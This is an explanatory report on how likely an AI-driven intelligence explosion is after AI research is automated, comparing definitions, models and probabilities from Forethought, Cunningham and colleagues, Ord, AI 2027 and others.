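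Even if the result is below the threshold today, there could still be a good chance of acceleration after full automation, because research effort would then respond more strongly to better AI. At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, or 0.56 of a doubling. If returns (r) were 1.2, multiplying the two would give about 0.7, and progress would slow down. In Forethought's model of full automation, doubling the level of software doubles the amount of research labour, so the product is r itself, and progress would speed up if r were 1.2.

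This comparison is only approximate, because Forethought's r is the return to cognitive labour alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use the return to all research inputs, including computing power for experiments. Full automation might therefore fail to meet their condition. One of their proposed methods for estimating the effect of an index point multiplies the improvement in each AI researcher by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They cite evidence that one point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. With returns of 1, meeting the condition would require AI researchers to account for about half of research spending if the figure is 30%, and slightly over 100%, which is impossible, if it is 15%. With returns of 2.1, the required share falls to about a quarter if the figure is 30% and about half if it is 15%. Cunningham and colleagues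 found no data on the actual share.

They also consider evidence from outside the calculation. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They cite a forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. This forecast is about automation, so it provides little evidence on whether r would exceed 1 afterwards.

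However, automated research might make the easy improvements and then stall. Much past progress may have come from better data, and some methods of improving data, such as filtering training text, seem to work only once. Political opposition could also slow deployment or data centre construction, although this would affect the chance of an explosion more than the value of r under fixed computing power.

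AI may also be much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the computation an AI system uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation at all, overall efficiency would only double. Progress could accelerate while AI was improving that process, then slow down once the other accounted for most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". r could be above 1 during the spurt, but the spurt might end before producing even one year's worth of progress at the recent pace.

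## How much does the definition of explosion change the number?

AI progress would accelerate during a growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe. Some definitions would count this as an explosion even if it soon ended, while others would require several years' worth of progress within a year or less. With the same inputs, Forethought's model can give a probability of 58%, 41%, 12% or 0%, depending on the definition.

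### The definitions in use

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two terms that people often confuse. They call acceleration "self-sustaining" when AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Other authors define an explosion less strictly.

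| Definition | Who uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| r above 1 after full automation | Eth and Davidson | The pace at the start, how quickly it rises and when it stops rising |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues; Tadepalli, for the long run | The same, and whether AI research is fully automated |
| Infinity in finite time | Cunningham and colleagues | The date |
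| Years of advances within months or less | Chan and colleagues | How many years and how many months |
| At least 3 or 10 years of progress within 1 year or 4 months | Forethought | Whether the pace is rising or falling |

"Recursive self-improvement" is a looser term than any of these. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which describes almost every technology. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it even where humans still do almost all the work. A probability of recursive self-improvement therefore counts as a probability of an explosion only if the forecaster says so.

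In the simplest model of full automation, the same cases count as an explosion whether the definition is r above 1, self-sustaining acceleration, or software becoming infinite in finite time. If r stays above 1, each doubling of software takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In Forethought's central case, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes 97% as long. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, software would become infinite after 11 months.

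The three definitions can give different answers when r can fall. Forethought's model has an effective limit, so no run reaches infinity, and the probability of an explosion defined as infinity in finite time is 0. Without the limit, the same inputs would give 58%, because every run with r above 1 would end in infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capabilities to actually become infinite, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration at a point in time, so it can begin and end, and they think even a temporary episode would be notable.

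### Five probabilities from one model

Forethought's simulations give a probability for any amount of progress in any length of time. The next table compares these probabilities with the chance that r starts above 1, which follows directly from the range of inputs. It also includes the model's two variants, one that allows for retraining time and one that starts from today's AI.

| Outcome | Average pace required, relative to recent AI progress | Main model | With retraining time | Starting from today's AI |
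|---|---|---|---|---|
| r above 1 at the start | None | 58% | 58% | 74% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 3 times | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 9 times | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 10 times | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 30 times | 12% | 14% | 24% |

For comparison, three years of recent progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three took it from there to OpenAI's o3.

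The near match between 58% and 57% is a coincidence. In a rough calculation with the limit 11 years away and p, the returns to parallel labour, set to 0.3, about 53% of runs have r above 1 and also fit three years of progress into some twelve-month period. Another 5% accelerate but never make that much progress in a year, and 4% make that much progress in a year while slowing down.

The chance of three years of progress within one year would fall to about 40% if the initial speed-up were always 2 and rise to about 74% if it were always 32, while the chance that r is above 1 would stay at 58%. The two probabilities also differ in the variant that starts from today's AI, where r has a higher median of 1.7.

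Two outcomes that require almost the same average pace can have very different probabilities. Three years of progress within four months requires 9 times the recent pace, and ten years within one year requires 10 times. But the first has a 41% chance and the second only 18%, because the second requires the fast pace to last three times as long and software to improve much further. In 40% of runs, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so the second outcome is impossible at any speed. Thirty years of progress within one year has a probability of 0, since the limit is never more than 16 years of progress away. Forethought thinks 30 times the recent pace would require a major change in how AI works.

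The probabilities for the higher thresholds also depend more on uncertain assumptions. In the variant that starts from today's AI, the chance of three years of AI progress within one year is almost unchanged, but the chance of ten years of progress within four months doubles. Forethought attributes the more dramatic explosions in this variant to its higher values of r and more distant limit.

Some forecasters care more about how far an explosion would go than how fast. Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Forethought equates a tenfold rise in effective compute with about one year of AI progress. An explosion that ended there would not meet any definition that requires three or ten years of progress, even if it took only a week.

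### Acceleration and compression can come apart

Two cases show why a probability of acceleration cannot stand in for a probability of compression. Both use Forethought's rule for doubling times, with p at 0.3 and r held constant, so they ignore the effective limit. Three years of AI progress again requires 24 doublings of software. If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the total time is:

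time for 24 doublings = first doubling time × (1 − q^24) / (1 − q)

| | Slow start | Fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 32 |
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 1.5 months | 2.9 days |
| Each doubling compared with the last (q) | 97% as long | 105% as long |
| 24th doubling | 21 days | 9 days |
| Time for three years of progress | About 25 months | About 4.4 months |

The slow start takes so long because an initial doubling of the pace of software progress leaves overall AI progress no faster than it was before full automation. Software and added chips each supplied half of earlier progress, so the doubling only makes up for the chips that are no longer being added.

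If r never fell, the slow start would eventually pass any test of compression. The twelve months beginning around month 23 would contain three years of progress, and software would become infinite after about 44 months. But with an effective limit 11 years away, overall AI progress would never be more than about a third faster than before automation. Acceleration therefore leads to an explosion in the sense of compression only if it lasts long enough.

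Progress in the fast start slows from the beginning, but the early doublings are so quick that the first year brings about five years of progress. The first three years of progress take 4.4 months, and the next three take about 15 months. Adding the effective limit lengthens the time for the first three to just under seven months.

This case is a problem for the claim by Chan and colleagues that an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. The fast start fits years of advances into months, as their definition requires, but it slows throughout. Tom Davidson co-wrote both their paper and the Forethought paper that supplies the doubling rule.

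Whether this is a real counterexample depends on what caused the initial 32-fold speed-up. If better software alone had taken AI from partial to full automation, progress would have sped up without more people or chips. That would have been self-sustaining acceleration, although it would have ended by the time the model begins. If extra chips had taken AI to full automation, the speed-up would have come from an outside input, and years of advances could follow without any self-sustaining acceleration. The claim by Chan and colleagues is therefore more plausible for the whole transition to automated research than for the period after full automation, which Forethought's 57% covers.

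### How progress becomes ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Unlike Forethought, they assume no jump in speed at full automation, so all the acceleration comes from the feedback loop.

They use the same equation as the historical estimates of r, with A for the level of software and E for research labour, and leave out bottlenecks from computing power and data:

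dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

After full automation, E rises in proportion to A. This follows directly if A measures how efficiently AI runs, because gains allow more copies to run. But if A measures training efficiency, gains produce more capable systems instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

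Replacing E with a multiple of A makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ − β). With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on recent estimates of how quickly software improves training efficiency. The total is:

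4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But progress reaches ten times today's speed only at the end of the 17 months. The nine doublings in that period would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the average speed is only 2.4 times today's. The last twelve months bring almost three years of software progress. If software supplies half of all AI progress, as Forethought assumes, that is about a year and a half of overall progress, which would not meet Forethought's threshold of three years of progress within one year.

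With the same values, software in the model becomes infinite after about 19 months. Progress is twice as fast after nine and a half months, ten times as fast after 17 and a hundred times as fast just before month 19. Raising the threshold from ten times to a hundred times therefore delays the explosion by only about seven weeks, because software is already close to becoming infinite. Chan and colleagues warn that such models break down as growth approaches infinity, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

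With the same r but Forethought's central p of 0.3, progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast. With the original values and an initial eightfold jump in speed at full automation, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about two weeks. All these cases have the same r, so they all count as explosions under a definition that requires only that r is above 1.

### Growth without a singularity

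In the models above, acceleration that never stops always ends in infinity. Ord shows that this is a feature of the equation, and that progress could keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity at any date. The standard equation makes the rate of improvement proportional to a power of the level of AI:

dA/dt = k × A^r

With r at 1, growth is exponential. With r even slightly above 1, it reaches a finite-time singularity, meaning that the model gives an infinite value at a definite date. Ord considers a different equation:

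dA/dt = A × log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises with A, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. It grows as a double exponential, meaning that its exponent also grows exponentially, but it remains finite at every date. This equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, perhaps because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Ord thinks this is a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or increasingly difficult discoveries could easily change the equation.

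Ord's more important argument is that improvement happens in steps. When a microphone picks up sound from its own speaker, the sound has to cross the room before the system can amplify it again. If the speaker is 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. AI systems also need time to develop an improvement and put it to use before they can build on it. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time.

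If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any period. Each trip brings a finite gain, so a singularity is impossible, however large the gains become. Ord proves that a singularity requires both of the following:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, however many trips there are;
- the gains from all the trips add up to infinity.

For a singularity, the generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total grows without bound and there is no singularity. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, infinitely many trips fit into one year, and even a small fixed gain on each trip would be enough for a singularity.

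Explosive progress in the ordinary sense does not require any of this. Suppose every trip takes three months, and the first five trips bring 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 doublings of software. The last four trips take a year and bring 30 doublings, more than the 24 that Forethought requires for three years of progress. The average doubling time falls from three months to less than six days and would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued, but there would be no singularity, because every trip would still take three months.

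Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the programs around a model can take seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI was replacing human researchers, settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time stopped falling, and eventually level off. Self-sustaining acceleration would end when that exponential growth began, although years of progress might still happen in months while the growth lasted.

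Acceleration over a limited period is also weak evidence of where progress is heading. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, and the pattern continued, growth would outpace every exponential but never reach a singularity. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a coming singularity from such measurements without strong assumptions about the equation that describes growth. Progress could be unmanageable even without a singularity. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast as it would be with humans alone, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. This would meet Forethought's test of ten years of progress within one year, even if the pace never rose again.

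### Converting between the two meanings of r

A simple formula converts Forethought's r into the exponent that Ord calls r. In Forethought's model, before the effective limit lowers returns, the two are related by:

Ord's r = 1 + p × (1 − 1/Forethought's r)

When p is 0.3, Forethought's median of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.05, and an exponent of 1.2 corresponds to a value of 3 in Forethought's notation. Someone who confused the two would badly misjudge how quickly progress accelerates, but would still be right about whether it accelerates, because both values pass 1 at the same point.

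The difference is easy to miss in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who divide λ by β to get an r of 1.39. The exponent in Ord's equation, 1 + λ − β, is also 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

### What has to accelerate

The choice of measure can determine whether progress counts as accelerating. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, as Ord points out, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a player of fixed strength. If one measure of AI ability grew as a double exponential, its logarithm would grow exponentially, at a constant growth rate.

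A definition based on compression is less exposed to this problem. It measures how soon AI will reach the level that the recent trend would have reached three years later, and converting that level to a logarithm does not change the date. Forecasters still have to agree on what the recent trend is and how to extend it.

Taking logarithms also doesn't change whether a quantity becomes infinite. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, is similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still lack other human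 abilities.

AI might also improve rapidly at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the "broad" capabilities that matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with gains concentrated in areas where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

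In this model, broad capabilities accelerate only if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh any decline in how much those capabilities gain from better algorithms. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes new improvements arrive 1.3% faster, efficiency accelerates, because 1.3 is above 1. But if the same 1% rise also makes broad capabilities 0.4% less responsive to further efficiency gains, the combined figure is 0.9, so progress in broad capabilities slows down while algorithms improve faster and faster.

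Forethought's 57% estimate does not account for this split, because its model uses a single measure of software. If broad capabilities came to depend on data that better algorithms could not supply, three years' worth of growth in effective compute might happen in one year without three years' worth of progress in medicine, engineering or most other fields.

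## How likely is superintelligence within a set time after automation?

Even if we knew that AI had made three years of progress in one year, we would not know what the resulting systems could do. Some forecasters therefore estimate how long AI would take to reach superintelligence after automating some part of AI research. That period starts and ends when AI reaches certain levels of ability, which each group defines differently.

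### Dividing human years by a speed-up

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland made a forecast of this kind for AI 2027 in April 2025. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training then stops growing. They divided the path to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work.

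The first step leads to the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher. The second leads to a "superintelligent AI researcher", which outperforms the best researcher at an AI company by twice as much as that person outperforms the company's median researcher. The last leads to artificial superintelligence, which, at every cognitive task, outperforms the best human professional by twice as much as that person outperforms the median professional.

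| Step | Time humans alone would need: median (80% range) | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time at the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

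If the speed-up stayed at 5 throughout the first step, four years of human work would take 4/5 of a year, or 9.6 months. But the speed-up rises exponentially as the work gets done. If it grows by a factor of g over the step, then:

calendar time = (human-only time / starting speed-up) × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

In the first step g is 5, so the last part of the formula is 0.8/1.61, or about 0.5. This halves the 9.6 months to 4.8.

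If every estimate takes its median value, 118 years of human work take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a longer median of 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. It is longer because an unusually slow step can add decades, while an unusually fast one can save only a few months. The simulation's 80% range, from June 2027 to after 2100, implies a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within about three months of automation and at least a 10% chance that it does not arrive this century.

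### Estimating the human-only times

The four-year estimate for the first step comes from a list of possible obstacles. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments to become one, and human engineers could build these in one to four years. The remaining 60% covers cases where training the missing skills needs much more computing power or new science. They guess two to 15 years for these, partly because game-playing AI overcame similar barriers within about a decade.

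They calculate the 19 years from two further guesses. The first is that AI research will have taken about ten years of effort, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches a company's median researcher. The second is that humans will need another five years to bring AI up to the best researcher, which makes the total 15 years, or 1.5 times as much. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19.

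The result is very sensitive to the guess of five years. If that step took ten years, the next would take 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the guess is one to 25 years. With those two values, the same formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, which span almost the whole range in the table. The 95-year figure for the last step extends the calculation by another one and a half jumps of this size, so any error in the original guess grows again.

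Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. They argue that any forecast of this period must, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch. Four gave a median of 0.55 years for the first step, compared with 0.3 in AI 2027's simulation. Three gave one year for the second step, which also takes 0.3 years in the simulation. But they thought humans would need only 11.5 years for the second step, compared with 19 in the table, which suggests that they expected a much smaller speed-up.

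### How much depends on the speed-up

If every speed-up in the table were half as large, the ten months would become about twenty. The simulation treats the speed-ups as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. One of their methods for estimating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher gives a 90% range of 8 to 139.

How much the speed-up grows after the first step matters even more. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the second step would take nine months and the third almost four years, for a total of about five years. If it rose to 250 and stopped there, the total would be 13 months.

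The rise from 25 to 250 is based on a survey of eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the forecasters. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing and interpreting experiments better. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so the speed is multiplied by 3.25 squared, or about 10. The calculation assumes that gains in skill beyond the human range speed up research as much as gains within it.

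Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questions whether the speed-up could reach the thousands and asks for more detail about which activities AI would have to accelerate. This criticism is fair, but the calculation above shows that speed-ups in the thousands save only about three months. Doubts that the speed-up could get far past 25 are more damaging.

One reason for such doubts is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot make it faster, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments. If each experiment taught researchers twice as much, progress would be twice as fast even if experiments took as long as before. This reply depends on there being a lot of room to choose experiments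 better, and they assume room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement. Their main evidence is that the best human researchers are far ahead of typical ones and show no sign of being near a limit. They call their reasoning about where the limit lies highly speculative.

The method also gives no answer for discoveries that humans could never make on their own, because it would divide an infinite human-only time by an infinite speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this problem and say they are not sure how to handle it.

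### The AI Futures Project's later estimates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that does not require guessing how long humans would take. It simulates how AI improves at coding and research taste, and how both affect the pace of research. To estimate how quickly research taste improves, the group looked at how fast AI has moved through the human range on various other measures.

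In this model, the time to superintelligence is measured from the first "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. An automated coder does not have to match the superhuman coder's speed or number of copies, so it is easier to build, and the period between it and superintelligence should be longer.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. His are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These effects take time, so they raise the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. If superintelligence has not arrived after one year, the model gives it a 23% chance of arriving in the next two, while Lifland's own estimates imply 43%.

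Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, gives similar odds for a different period in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The period runs from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though different systems may excel in different fields.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Within 1 year | Within a longer period |
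|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | About 50% | At most 90% by 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | 26% | 43% within 3 years |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | 30% | 60% within 3 years |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% | 50% within 4 years, 75% within 10 |

Alexander's starting point probably comes later than Lifland's, since it requires AI to do far more than write code. Less progress should then remain before superintelligence, which should make his probabilities higher. They are lower, so the two forecasters seem to disagree about how fast AI will progress.

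Another difference from AI 2027 is that computing power keeps growing in the newer model. This makes very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, because extra chips can sustain a takeoff that would have stalled on software alone. Even so, the newer model's median takeoff is slower than AI 2027's. It gives a 38% chance of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as AI 2027's median.

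The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model update accounts for retraining time, which slows the takeoff somewhat and makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two of his inputs for research taste because of forthcoming test results, and this has the opposite effect. His figures of 26% and 43% predate both changes.

The update also specifies that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group had not been consistent about this before, so it is unclear how much the December figures already allow for such delays. Readers who expect intervention have to adjust the new forecasts for it.

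Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, makes substantial adjustments to the model's results based on his own judgement. He estimates the time from an automated coder to AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. To allow for automated chip production, he caps this time in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. Whatever the underlying model shows, these caps guarantee a chance of about 25% or more that the transition takes at most two years, and about 50% or more that it takes at most five. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of simulations, in case the model omits steps that cannot be rushed.

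### Why r does not settle the question

The chance of reaching superintelligence depends on how far away it is as well as on r. Suppose different forecasters all accept the central run of Forethought's model, in which r starts at 1.2, but set the bar for superintelligence at different distances from the start:

| Progress needed for superintelligence, at the recent pace | Time to reach it in the central run |
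|---|---|
| 3 years | About 7 months |
| 6 years | About 26 months |
| 7 years | About 6 years |
| 8 years | About 40 years |

Superintelligence arrives within a year under the first bar but takes decades under the last, even though r and everything else about the run are the same. Progress becomes extremely slow as software approaches the effective limit. Someone who knows only that r starts above 1 cannot tell these cases apart.

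An earlier model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023, illustrates the same problem. According to AI 2027, it gave a 65% chance of a software explosion after full automation, but the median explosion increased effective compute only 100-fold to 1,000-fold. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, that is two or three years of progress. Someone who thought superintelligence would take six years of progress at that rate could accept the 65% and still think that software alone would probably not produce it.

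Superintelligence could also arrive without acceleration. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December model, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, a separate result from the 38% chance of matching the older forecast's pace. Yet the chance of superintelligence within three years is 43%, because computing power keeps growing and automated coding still helps.

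The definition of superintelligence leaves it uncertain how capable an AI must be to qualify. The December model defines its superintelligent AI researcher by its lead over human researchers, measured in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is one in 1,000, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI would have to be about 9.3 above it. No human has ever been that far above the median, so nobody can observe how much better such a researcher would be or how much effective compute it would take to build one.

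Superintelligence also covers more than AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by adding about half the distance between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, because they expect skill at AI research to transfer to other fields. If it transferred poorly, superintelligence would be further away even if r stayed the same.

### Comparing AI 2027 with Forethought's model

Forethought roughly estimates that its model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. To make this comparison, its researchers had to convert levels of ability into years of AI progress.

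They treat AI 2027's superhuman coder as roughly equivalent to Forethought's fully automated researcher. They then use world rankings to measure the distance from there to a superintelligent AI researcher:

- The median researcher at an AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so going from the median to the best is a 1,000-fold improvement in rank.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, a further millionfold improvement.
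- Forethought's automated researcher matches the company's average researcher, who is somewhat better than the median. The best human is about a 100-fold improvement on that.

Multiplying the last two gives a 100-million-fold improvement in rank. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this is equivalent to a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress at tenfold a year. In AI 2027's median forecast, this progress takes eight months, and reaching superintelligence takes another five. If those five months contain four more years of progress, the total is ten years of progress in 13 months. About 20% of runs in Forethought's model are at least that fast, and the model gives an 18% chance of ten years of progress within one year.

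The four years are an assumption, and the result depends on it. In Forethought's model, superintelligence lies beyond the effective limit in 40% of runs if it is 10 years of progress away, and in 70% if it is 13 years of progress away, however fast AI research becomes.

If the conversion is right, both groups are forecasting the same event with computing power held fixed, and AI 2027 gives it a 50% chance while Forethought's model gives it 20%. They disagree partly about how much new abilities are worth. Davidson doubled his estimate of r to allow for more capable systems, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think he should have raised it more. They argue that a human chess champion could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs, so extra time or copies cannot always make up for a lack of ability. Their guess of five years between the median and the best researcher implies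 an r of about 4, although they count doublings of the research speed-up instead of doublings of software.

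## What changes when computing power is held fixed?

Forethought holds computing power constant in its model without expecting it to stay constant. Other authors assume fixed computing power for different reasons, and a reader needs to know which reason applies to use the resulting probability correctly.

### Three meanings of fixed compute

Some modellers hold compute fixed as a simplification. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, hold everything except the quality of AI algorithms constant because they are studying a short period. The distortion is small only if the period is in fact short. In the central run of Forethought's model, three years of progress take about seven months. If the stock of chips triples every year, it would not quite double in that time. With an initial speed-up of 2, the same progress takes about 29 months, and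 the stock would grow 14-fold.

Holding compute fixed can also test whether software would be enough by itself. Eth and Davidson of Forethought use it this way when they argue that automated researchers could create far more advanced AI within months "even with fixed computing power". This test doesn't require expecting compute to stay fixed, just as an engineer can ask whether a bridge would stand with one cable missing without expecting anyone to remove the cable.

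The third meaning is a forecast that the supply of chips will stop growing, perhaps because of a war or a shortage of electricity. Cunningham and colleagues mention power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints. Only this third meaning is a condition on the real world, with a probability of its own. Multiplying Forethought's 57% by, for example, a 5% chance that the chip supply stops growing gives about 3%. That is the chance that the supply stops growing and an explosion happens anyway, not the overall chance of an explosion. In Forethought's model, extra chips never slow progress, so if its other assumptions hold, the chance of three years of progress within one year is at least 57% when the chip supply keeps growing.

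When the stock of chips grows, it may be unclear whether an explosion was a software explosion. Suppose AI makes four years of progress in the year after full automation while the stock of chips triples. If chips normally supply half a year of progress per year, software supplied the other three and a half. But the new chips also ran more AI researchers and more experiments. In Forethought's equation, with λ at 0.6, tripling both makes software research 3^0.6, or 1.9, times as fast, so software might have achieved much less without the new chips. This case would count as a software explosion if software only has to supply most of the progress, but it might not if software has to be enough without the added chips. Nobody could check that second condition by rerunning the year without them.

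### The elasticity of substitution

Whether software would be enough depends heavily on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how strongly buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change.

Suppose a company spends equal amounts on researchers and chips, and researchers then become twice as expensive relative to chips. If σ is 2, the company will use four times (2²) as much computing power per researcher, and wages will fall from half of its spending to a third. If σ is 0.5, it will use about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much, and wages will rise to 59% of spending. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

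A standard formula turns σ into a prediction about the pace of research. With labour and computing power given equal weight and both starting at 1, it reads:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The next table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power does not.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
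|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No maximum |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | About 250,000 | No maximum |

Forethought's equation is the case where σ is exactly 1, so its 57% already assumes that scarce computing power sets no maximum pace. Whitfill and Wu work out what never-ending acceleration would require in each case:

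- If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1.
- If σ is 1, labour's weight multiplied by λ/β must be above 1. This product is Forethought's r.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. The weight given to computing power also matters when σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill find that a weight of about two thirds cuts the returns to about a third of their previous value, which puts them below 1.

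### The sceptical case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out the main objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software-only singularity would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but argue that AI research also needs data from experiments, which run on chips. Of the software fields they studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledge that it doesn't show how far ideas could replace them.

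Erdil and Barnett look to other industries for evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett argue that a value this low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The formula above supports this claim for most plausible values of r. As labour becomes abundant, adding more of it helps less, so r falls. If σ is below 1 and the two inputs start with equal weight, r reaches 1 once labour has grown by this factor:

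(2 × starting r − 1)^(1/|ρ|)

If σ is 0.7 and r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends once AI labour has grown 2.2-fold. Even if r starts at 1.8, acceleration ends after about ninefold growth. With fixed chips, AI labour grows in proportion to software, so in both cases software would have improved less than tenfold by then.

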